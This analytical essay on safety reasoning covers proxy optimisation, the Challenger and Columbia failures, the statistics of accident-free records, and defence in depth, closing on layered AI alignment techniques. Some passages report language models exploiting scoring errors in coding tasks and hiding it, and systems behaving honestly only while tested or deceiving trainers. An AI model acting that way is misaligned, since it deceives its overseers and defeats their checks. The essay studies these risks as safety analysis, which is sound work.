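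A search can find errors in a proxy without an adaptive attacker, though Pope is right that an attacker makes matters worse. The proxy that was wrong about one option in a million never changed, and the search still chose that option every time. Garrabrant says his argument applies to any optimisation, not only the adversarial kind. A training algorithm that rewards high scores also rewards behaviour that gets them by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. Neth cites reports from 2025 that language models exploit such mistakes in programming tasks and conceal it.

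Pope's 99 percent is the share of attempts that produce a system with good values, and a search through situations doesn't reduce that share. If 99 percent is instead the share of situations in which a system behaves well, the remaining 1 percent may be exactly the situations that a search finds. Developers who can only observe behaviour may struggle to tell which figure they have measured.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

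Good behaviour in ordinary tests doesn't help much in deciding between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both expect it. A better experiment would be to give a model a small, known error in its goal, then have each model help train its successor for several rounds. Christiano's view predicts that the error will shrink, even in situations unlike those the trainers used to correct it. If the error disappears in the tests but returns when conditions change, that would favour Yudkowsky.

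In the 2018 exchange published by MIRI, Christiano suggested finding and testing simple tasks on which the two participants expected different results. Pessimists can reply that the danger begins only with more capable systems, which might also recognise a test. A success would then prove less, but it should still count as some evidence. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* complains that pessimists treat every AI that is hard to steer as confirmation, but don't change their minds when the problem turns out to be easy to fix. Both sides could avoid this by writing down their predictions before the experiment.

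Pope's claim needs a different test. Developers could train copies of a model against the same imperfect scoring system for increasingly long periods, and have people check how often each copy exploits a mistake in the scoring. The comparison with computer security would look much weaker if the rate stayed level with longer training, but if it kept rising, the absence of an attacker would provide little reassurance.

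## What a record without accidents can show

When engineers can't calculate how much harm a flaw could do, they usually still know its history. Even if the flaw has turned up many times without causing an accident, that record may be a poor guide to the damage next time unless there is a law describing how the damage grows. For a crack in an aircraft, a growth law can justify some predictions of safety based on the crack's history.

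### The space shuttle's O-rings

The space shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel booster rockets, which workers assembled from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and putty was meant to keep hot gas away from them. According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. But on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into one of them.

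The two organisations responded by deciding how much damage they could accept. By 1984 Thiokol had calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held the pressure, so NASA went on launching. Then in April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal the joint, but this one never did. Only the second ring stopped the leak, and the gas had damaged that one too.

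Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, then placed a formal constraint on further launches but waived it for each one. On 28 January 1986, Challenger took off with its O-rings at 31 °F (about −1 °C), 22 °F colder than on any earlier flight. Gas escaped through a booster joint, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He was especially scornful of the officials' argument for flying, in which they claimed "a safety factor of three". They based this on an earlier flight, when the gas had eaten through a third of a ring's radius, and on an experiment in which a ring failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep.

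Feynman compared this to a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times the expected load, in case the traffic is heavier or the steel weaker than they think. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The design of the booster joint allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant the engineers had misunderstood how it worked.

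NASA did have a formula for predicting erosion, but it came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material. Some of the data points were a factor of two away from the curve, so if the formula predicted erosion through a third of the radius, erosion through two-thirds would have been no surprise. Feynman lists several other uncertainties.

The supposed margin also depended on who calculated it. Mulloy told the commission it was a factor of two and a half, because a ring had sealed in tests with 0.125 inches missing and the worst damage in flight to a joint between segments was 0.053 inches. A questioner reminded him that his earlier flight reviews had compared 0.095 inches with a predicted 0.090, a margin of about 5 percent.

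The flight history contained a warning about cold weather. On the evening before the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern in the temperatures. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident added the flights without damage. Rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63 °F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66 °F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

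That figure slightly overstates the link between cold and damage, because the dividing line between cold and warm was chosen after the data were known. Also, in 1984 NASA began testing the joints for leaks at a higher air pressure that blew holes in the putty, and all four cold flights came after that change. A fairer comparison uses only the fifteen flights after the change. In the commission's list, the joints between segments were damaged on all four cold flights and two of the eleven warm ones.

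### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls what happened at NASA "the normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, explains that people gradually come to treat something abnormal as normal. People at NASA could keep flying with a dangerous joint by deciding each time only that the latest damage was not much worse than damage they had already accepted. Because they raised the limit on acceptable damage whenever a flight exceeded it, the limit could not serve as a warning. After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, Thiokol told NASA that low temperatures made a leak past the first ring more likely, and that the condition was undesirable but acceptable.

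Vaughan thinks poor communication between the layers of NASA, which she calls "structural secrecy", made this worse. Senior managers in the shuttle programme apparently didn't know about Mulloy's launch constraint. Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed, which Mulloy called a mistake. Thiokol had requested the closure while it was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he said he had been asked to do it.

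Feynman found something similar in the shuttle's main engines. The FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a broken one, in effect relying on damage tolerance. Feynman accepted that this approach might work, but the FAA was considering it only for well-tested materials and models, and NASA had neither for these engines. He was much more impressed by the shuttle's software, whose testers treated every error as serious. Managers had already suggested cutting back those tests as unnecessary so late in the programme, so a good record can also lead managers to weaken the safeguard that produced it.

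Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. The original requirements said that the shuttle's external fuel tank must not shed debris, yet debris hit the shuttle on every flight. According to NASA, investigators found that foam had come off one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, on at least 7 of the 72 missions with usable pictures. In October 2002, a large piece from that area hit one of the boosters without doing major damage. Managers ordered work on a redesign, but Spaceflight Now reported that they did not declare an "in-flight anomaly", so the shuttle could keep flying in the meantime. CBS News described documents from before the next launch that called the tank "safe to fly with no new concerns and no added risk".

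On the flight after that one, foam hit Columbia's left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the schedule and managers' belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle outweighed engineers' worries about the strike while Columbia was in orbit. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven.

The board's report used Vaughan's theory but isn't independent support for it, because she wrote most of one chapter. Another problem, which Downer raised about Aloha, is that every working machine has oddities that turn out to be harmless. Feynman's criterion helps with this. A past escape is reassuring only if engineers understand what caused the oddity and what limits it. NASA met neither condition for the O-rings, and it could have known that before the accident.

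### How people judge near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) write in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations learn more easily from obvious failures than from near misses, in which luck helped to prevent a failure. They distinguish the risk a person feels from the risk a statistician would calculate. They hypothesise that people count a near miss as a success, and so feel safer afterwards even if the calculated risk is the same.

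One of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments separated the two kinds of risk. Both groups saw the same data on past failures, from which they could calculate the risk, but only one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. Any difference in their choices would therefore be due to the paragraph.

Whether it is a mistake to feel safer depends on how much is already known. Suppose good records show that one hurricane in ten floods a certain street. A resident whose house stayed dry last time should feel no safer, because the chance of a flood in the next hurricane is still one in ten. If nobody knows the odds, a dry house is slight evidence that the street survives hurricanes well. But if the resident had thought that hurricanes never came so close, the last one is also evidence that they come more often than expected. NASA's managers focused on the fact that foam had done little harm, and much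 less on the fact that it kept coming off.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) argue in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that near misses can make people either bolder or more cautious. Someone who thinks of the last hurricane as a disaster that didn't happen may skip insurance, while someone who thinks of it as a disaster that almost happened may buy it.

### How much a run of successes proves

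Statisticians can say how reassuring a clean record should be. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

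*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 successes and no failures, for example, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, there would have been at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure by now. The approximation 3/*n* is accurate enough for most purposes, but it is too high when *n* is very small, so this table uses the full formula.

| Record without a disaster | Trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
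|---|---|---|
| Known foam losses from the left bipod ramp before Columbia's last flight | 6 | 39 percent |
| Shuttle flights before Challenger | 24 | 12 percent |
| A hypothetical longer record | 300 | 1 percent |
| A much longer one | 300,000 | 0.001 percent |

Six harmless foam losses were therefore compatible with a more than one in three chance that the next would destroy the shuttle. NASA knew of only four of the six at the time, because nobody had noticed the other two until the investigators asked for another look at the pictures.

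Feynman reported that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four successful flights in a row would happen 79 percent of the time if the engineers were right, and almost always if the managers were. That record was therefore only weak evidence for the managers' figure, and they would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to establish it.

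Other evidence supported the engineers. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Columbia's breakup was NASA's second shuttle loss in 113 missions.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the next trial is like the earlier ones. None of the 24 flights had taken off with O-rings anywhere near as cold as Challenger's, so even the 12 percent limit did not apply to that launch. The rule also counts only disasters. As Feynman points out, a system with a fairly high failure rate will usually have visible trouble before it has an accident, and an analyst who counts every safe landing as a success ignores that evidence.

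### Failure rates too small to test

Some safety requirements are far stricter than anything NASA's managers claimed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their work on the problem began with requirements for less than one failure in 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years, in some critical systems. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating such a rate would take roughly 342,000 years of failure-free operation by a single unit, or 342 years by a thousand identical units.

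Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that engineers often cannot meet requirements like this, and more often still cannot show that a program meets them, even if it does.

A different calculation makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose someone starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. Once it has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is

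*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing then has an even chance of running without failure for the next 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of doing so for the next million.

Engineers can try to get round this by studying what is inside the program instead of only watching it run. For example, they might have two teams write it separately and use both versions. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred affects both versions, they will fail together once in 10 million hours. To rule this out by testing, the engineers would have to run the pair for about as long as they would have had to run a single program, so without that testing they are assuming independence in place of the evidence they were missing.

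Bayesian methods, which combine a prior belief with the evidence, let engineers give credit for a careful design. Suppose that reviewers think there is a probability *q* that a program contains any dangerous fault, and that it cannot fail dangerously without one. After *n* uses with no failure, the chance of failure on the next use is at most

(*q* / (1 − *q*)) × 0.37/*n*

A fault that made failures frequent would almost certainly have produced one by now, and a fault that causes them extremely rarely is unlikely to do so on the next use. The worst case is in between, at about one failure in *n* uses. The factor of 0.37 is the chance that such a fault would have caused no failures so far.

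If *q* is 10 percent and the program has worked 10,000 times, the chance of failure on the next use is at most about 1 in 245,000. Someone with no prior information would estimate it at about 1 in 10,000. The chance that the program will ever fail also stays below 10 percent, however long people use it.

The weak point is *q*, because reviewers can't check it against a long record of similar programs unless somebody has kept one. They might base it on how simple the program is, how its makers tested it, or a mathematical proof. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. For such software, most of the confidence has to come from an argument about the design, and that argument may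 be wrong.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the risk only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The full probability is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

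where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise version of the original calculation would hardly change the result. If the report's estimate had been 10 percent, the same doubt about its argument would barely have changed it.

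A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. A correct calculation can also give a wrong result if the model behind it is incomplete. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.

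Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety argument relies on a record without accidents. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. An influential version of the argument put an upper bound of 2 in a billion per year on one of the risks from a collider in New York State. The argument had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that it contained a flaw.

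In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the reasoning. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had survived by luck could examine the record. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using data on when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

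The new limit was lower than the old one, so this flaw was not a sign of danger. An argument that something is safe can contain a mistake even when the thing is perfectly safe, so P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, may be far smaller than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate. In an illustration for the Large Hadron Collider, they accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and assume a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. The risk of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they think anyone who claims the risk is that low needs to give a reason.

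They also answer the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world, but it seems just as likely that not dropping it would, so the two risks cancel. They grant that their own argument may also be flawed. But even if there is a 90 percent chance that we should take the report's figure at face value, the risk in the example would still be about one in 10 million instead of one in a billion.

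A second argument can reduce the doubt. If it also gives a risk of one in a billion, has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and is independent of the first, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk then falls to about 2 in a billion. But if one flaw in a hundred affects both arguments, perhaps because they rely on the same physics, the total risk is about 11 in a billion. The physicists Giddings and Mangano used this approach in 2008, with three successive arguments that black holes from the Geneva collider would be harmless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses how courts should treat such claims, reports that Mangano has also spoken of probabilities below 10^−40. No argument is reliable enough to support that number, even if the experiment is perfectly safe.

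### Why airliners are so safe anyway

Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and only a handful end in a fatal accident. Theorists may doubt that engineers can demonstrate extremely low accident rates, but the obvious reply is that engineers have achieved them. When the Airbus A320 introduced computers essential to flying the aircraft, the British regulator certified it. *Design for Validation* reports that the regulator's own head of avionics conceded that he and his colleagues could not fully verify the software.

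The reply is right about the aircraft, but most of the evidence for their safety came after they entered service. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, say that no one can soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software is in operation. A large fleet can accumulate more flying hours in a few years than any test programme could.

Those hours also limit how much risk a possible flaw in a safety argument can add. Suppose engineers claim that a part will fail once in a billion hours, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed and the part will fail once every 10,000 hours. Before the first flight, that possibility adds 1 in 10 million per hour to the risk, a hundred times the claimed figure. If the fleet then flies 30 million hours without such a failure, the Bayesian formula above shows that the possibility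 of a flaw can add at most about 1 in 80 billion per hour, roughly 1 percent of the claimed figure, so the argument and the record together justify more confidence than either could alone.

NASA could never have built up that kind of record with the shuttle. Even if all 113 missions had been perfect, the upper limit on the failure rate would still have been about 2.6 percent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that nobody reading its report would live to see space launches become as routine as air travel. A disaster that could happen only once, such as the destruction of the Earth, can have no record of earlier accidents.

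Airlines and manufacturers also repair the fleet after an accident or a worrying discovery, so today's low accident rate belongs to aircraft that engineers have corrected many times. Keeping the rate low depends on people reporting near misses and inspecting parts, which they may do less carefully if they take the good record as proof that the danger has gone. It also depends on future flights resembling past ones. Millions of hours on young Boeing 737s could not show how their joints would hold up after twenty years of salt air, and hours flown with one version of a program are evidence about the next version only if the changes leave the critical functions alone.

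## Whether several weak layers make one strong defence

Engineers who can't show that one safeguard is reliable enough often rely on several layers instead, a practice they call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates its appeal by comparing one safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail in only one in 10 billion cases.

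The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. But the comparison doesn't show how often that happens. If all ten of Dung and Mai's safeguards share the same weakness, they fail together 10 percent of the time, ten times as often as the single better safeguard.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the chance that they all fail only if the failure of one layer is no evidence about whether the next will fail. This condition can be false even if nobody copies anyone else's mistakes.

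### Hard situations

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when two people write the same program separately. They imagined a large population of programmers who might have been given the job. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose program would get it wrong. If we pick two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs receive in use gives

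P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var(θ) is the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from one input to another. The first term is what we get by multiplying the two failure rates. The variance is never negative, so on average two such programs fail together at least as often as multiplication predicts. The two figures agree only if practically every input is equally difficult.

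Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together in 26 percent of cases, not 25. The coins don't affect each other and are connected only by the shared condition.

The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose 1 percent of situations are hard, each layer fails in half of these, and none fails in the rest. Each layer then fails in 0.5 percent of all situations. Multiplying those rates for two layers implies that both fail in 0.0025 percent of situations, but the true figure is 1 percent × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25 percent, which is a hundred times higher.

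| Layers | All fail, if failures were independent | All fail, with shared hard situations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 800 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 102,400 |

Each extra layer halves the risk instead of dividing it by 200, because the first layer has already handled all the easy situations. Only the hard ones reach the second layer, which fails in half of them.

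Extra layers still help in this example, but very high reliability takes many of them. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that each fail twice in 10,000 uses and decide by majority vote. Five versions would be enough to bring the combined failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it took seventeen with the variation in difficulty that they thought plausible. They had to invent that variation because hardly anyone had measured it.

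An adversary makes the problem worse by choosing hard situations on purpose. If every situation is hard, both layers of a two-layer defence fail a quarter of the time. With ten layers, about one hard situation in a thousand still gets through, and an attacker who can try a thousand different ones has a better than even chance of finding one that does.

So far both layers have found the same situations hard. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite a more general formula for two layers, A and B, of different types:

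P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two layers tend to fail in the same situations and negative if one tends to be reliable where the other is not. If each layer fails half the time in its own separate 1 percent of situations and never elsewhere, the covariance exactly cancels the product and the layers never fail together. The choice of a second layer should therefore depend on where it fails as well as how often. If a smoke detector sometimes misses fires with little smoke, adding a heat detector helps much more than adding a second smoke detector of the same model, even if the heat detector is less reliable overall.

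### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

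Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for every program, because a common set might have filtered out the shared mistakes they were looking for. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked 28th version.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

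One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and a Californian program failed all of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably not have shared even one. Using the Californian program as a backup would not have prevented any of the Virginia program's failures.

That pair was unusually bad, but Knight and Leveson's counts also show how a typical pair would have done. On average, a single program failed on about 702 of the million tests. Two programs chosen at random failed together on about 13, compared with the 0.4 expected if their failures had been independent. If one correct program is enough to prevent harm, adding a second reduced failures by a factor of about 54, rather than the factor of about 1,900 expected from multiplying their failure rates. The second program was well worth having, but an engineer who relied on the multiplied figure would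 have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 36.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing removes individual slips but leaves shared misunderstandings. They didn't think an unclear specification was to blame.

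Programs that share a mistake don't always fail together. The mistake with cosines caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times. The number of faults that programs share is therefore a poor measure of how often they fail together.

The experiment used student programmers and one small problem. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless, but some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

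Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tried 69 combinations of AI model, coding software and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entrance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million main tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

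Using different programming languages did little to prevent programs from failing on the same tests. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs had failed on exactly the same tests.

They nevertheless consider the method useful, because groups of three programs that took a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting a little, because one terrible program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting that program. This helps if nobody knows in advance which program is bad, but more testing might have identified it more cheaply.

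### A backup that may be perfect

Engineers can't establish independence by testing when a system must almost never fail, as the earlier example of two separately written versions showed. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the other reasons for assuming independence are also too weak.

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply probabilities without that assumption. The idea grew out of Littlewood's work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software, so someone might plausibly claim that its design had no faults, which nobody could claim about the main system.

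Let *p*_A be the probability that the main system fails on a given demand, and *p*_B the probability that the backup contains any flaw that could ever make it fail. If the backup has no such flaw, the reactor shuts down safely every time. So

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is flawed) = *p*_A × *p*_B

If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup is flawed, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

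The multiplication is sound because *p*_B is the probability that the backup was built with a flaw, not the rate at which it fails. A difficult demand makes an ordinary backup more likely to fail, but it can't make the backup more likely to have been built with a flaw. Whether it has a flaw stays the same from one demand to the next, so *p*_B doesn't vary with difficulty and there is no covariance to add. Littlewood and Rushby also make the worst-case assumption that a flawed backup fails every time the main system does.

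The same reasoning would not work for a backup that is known to fail once in 100 demands, even though the number is the same. The backup might fail every time the main system does, and then the pair would fail once in 1,000 demands, no better than the main system alone.

Engineers still have to estimate both numbers, and a mistake can affect both estimates. For example, if everyone has misunderstood what the reactor needs in an emergency, both systems may do the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability *C* that something undermines both systems at once:

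P(both fail) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which is also a recommended limit for such claims in the British nuclear industry. In the example, this doubles the total to 1 in 50,000. Making the backup ten times less likely to be flawed would then lower the total only to about 1 in 91,000, and no improvement to either system could lower it below *C*.

Shared parts are one source of such failures. Airbus uses differently designed channels in its flight controls, and Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure where it had done so. But they describe a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor method of filtering sensor data in a part of the software that had no differently designed backup.

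*p*_B is as hard to check as the probability of a dangerous fault in the Bayesian formula for clean records, and even a valid mathematical proof may rely on a faulty specification. If engineers find a single flaw in the backup, the claim that it is perfect is false and they have to replace it. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers backups that are only "quasi-perfect".

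### Seven keys and twenty codes

A layer that might be perfect is very different from one that its designers only hope will often work. The seven hidden keys that protect a password file in Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* are layers of the weaker type, since a single bug that exposes the whole disk defeats them all. Each hiding place also needs its own code, which might contain such a bug.

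The table illustrates both points with invented numbers. Suppose a thief has a 5 percent chance of being able to read the whole disk and, if he can't, a 10 percent chance of finding each key. The table also shows what happens if each extra key adds one percentage point to the chance of a bug that exposes the disk.

| Keys | Chance of theft, bug risk fixed | Chance of theft, bug risk rising |
|---|---|---|
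| 1 | 14.5 percent | 14.5 percent |
| 2 | 6.0 percent | 6.9 percent |
| 3 | 5.1 percent | 7.1 percent |
| 7 | 5.0 percent | 11.0 percent |

A second key helps in both columns, but any further keys are either useless or harmful. The 5 percent is the chance of something that defeats every key at once, so it plays the same part as *C* does at the power station.

Yudkowsky's other example is an amateur who invents twenty secret codes and applies them one after another, reasoning that an enemy can't break them all. In the dialogue, the US National Security Agency gives the result to an intern, who breaks it in an afternoon. Each code may stop most people, but someone trained to break one could probably break the other nineteen, so they are all weak against the same attackers.

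He concludes that a system needs one main defence meant to work by itself, supported by a short and convincing argument. He allows fallbacks, provided they don't make the system harder to understand or give attackers more to attack. For passwords, the hash is the main defence and restricting access to the file is the fallback. He also concedes that two true assumptions are better than one false one, so the simplest argument isn't always the best.

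This advice is easier to follow for passwords than for many other things, because cryptographers have good hash functions. Hospitals have no equivalent for preventing dose errors. Where nobody knows how to build a strong main defence, people have to choose among imperfect layers or stop the activity.

### Whether to pay for another layer

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney (posting as OscarD, 2025) became suspicious of defence in depth because he had only ever heard people praise it. He accepts that the first improvements to a new layer are often easier than further improvements to an old one, and that different threats may need different layers. A layer can also help without stopping an attack. An outpost too weak to hold back an army can still delay it and warn the defenders, so the other layers may fail less often than usual.

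But he thinks layers help less under several conditions:

- They share a weakness, as when the alarms, cameras and digital locks of a building all use one power supply.
- A capable adversary can get through anything below a certain strength.
- The budget is so small that dividing it leaves every layer too weak.
- One option is much better value than the others. He suggests that faster testing and approval of vaccines might have been a better use of resources early in the Covid pandemic than masks, contact tracing and lockdowns.
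- Extra layers make the whole system so complicated that its designers overlook a mistake.

One commenter argued that several layers don't make a strong defence if each is far too weak for the threat, saying that nobody would line up six children in front of a tank and call it defence in depth.

Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers don't choose between many poor barriers and one good one. They use several, zeshen said, because even a barrier that looks excellent may fail, and having several has never justified making any of them weaker. OscarD replied that budgets are limited, so spending on a new layer leaves less money for strengthening an old one.

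They answer different questions. If another layer costs nothing and doesn't interfere with the rest, zeshen is right that it can only help. When the layers have to share a budget, the choice depends on how often the same situation defeats several of them. Suppose a company can afford either one strong layer that fails 0.1 percent of the time or three weak ones that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the weak layers fail independently, the two options fail equally often. But if 1 percent of situations defeat all three for a shared reason, and they otherwise fail independently, they fail together about 1.1 percent of the time, roughly eleven times as often as the strong layer.

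However, the strong layer may be less reliable than it looks. If there is a 1 percent chance that the argument for it is wrong and it doesn't work at all, its failure rate is also about 1.1 percent. Adding one weak layer behind it would reduce this to about 0.11 percent, as long as the same mistake didn't affect both layers. The second layer is valuable mainly because the company might have misjudged the first, which is a good reason for Yudkowsky's fallbacks.

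### Layers of AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, have no main line of defence that they all trust. Dung and Mai quote the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". Dung and Mai think defence in depth is better than searching for one perfect technique, but only if the layered techniques don't all fail under the same conditions.

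To find out, Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. They published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026. The counts below come from the table in their preprint.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a system's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly | 5 |
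| Learning from AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, following written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable system | 6 |
| Debate | Two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
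| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker systems, and a stronger one learns from the results | 2 |

Six of the seven techniques may fail if a system draws dangerous lessons from its training, for instance by learning to be honest only while its trainers are testing it. No other condition threatens as many of the techniques. Four may fail if AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps, and four if systems begin deceiving their trainers early in development. Four also depend on work being much easier to check than to do.

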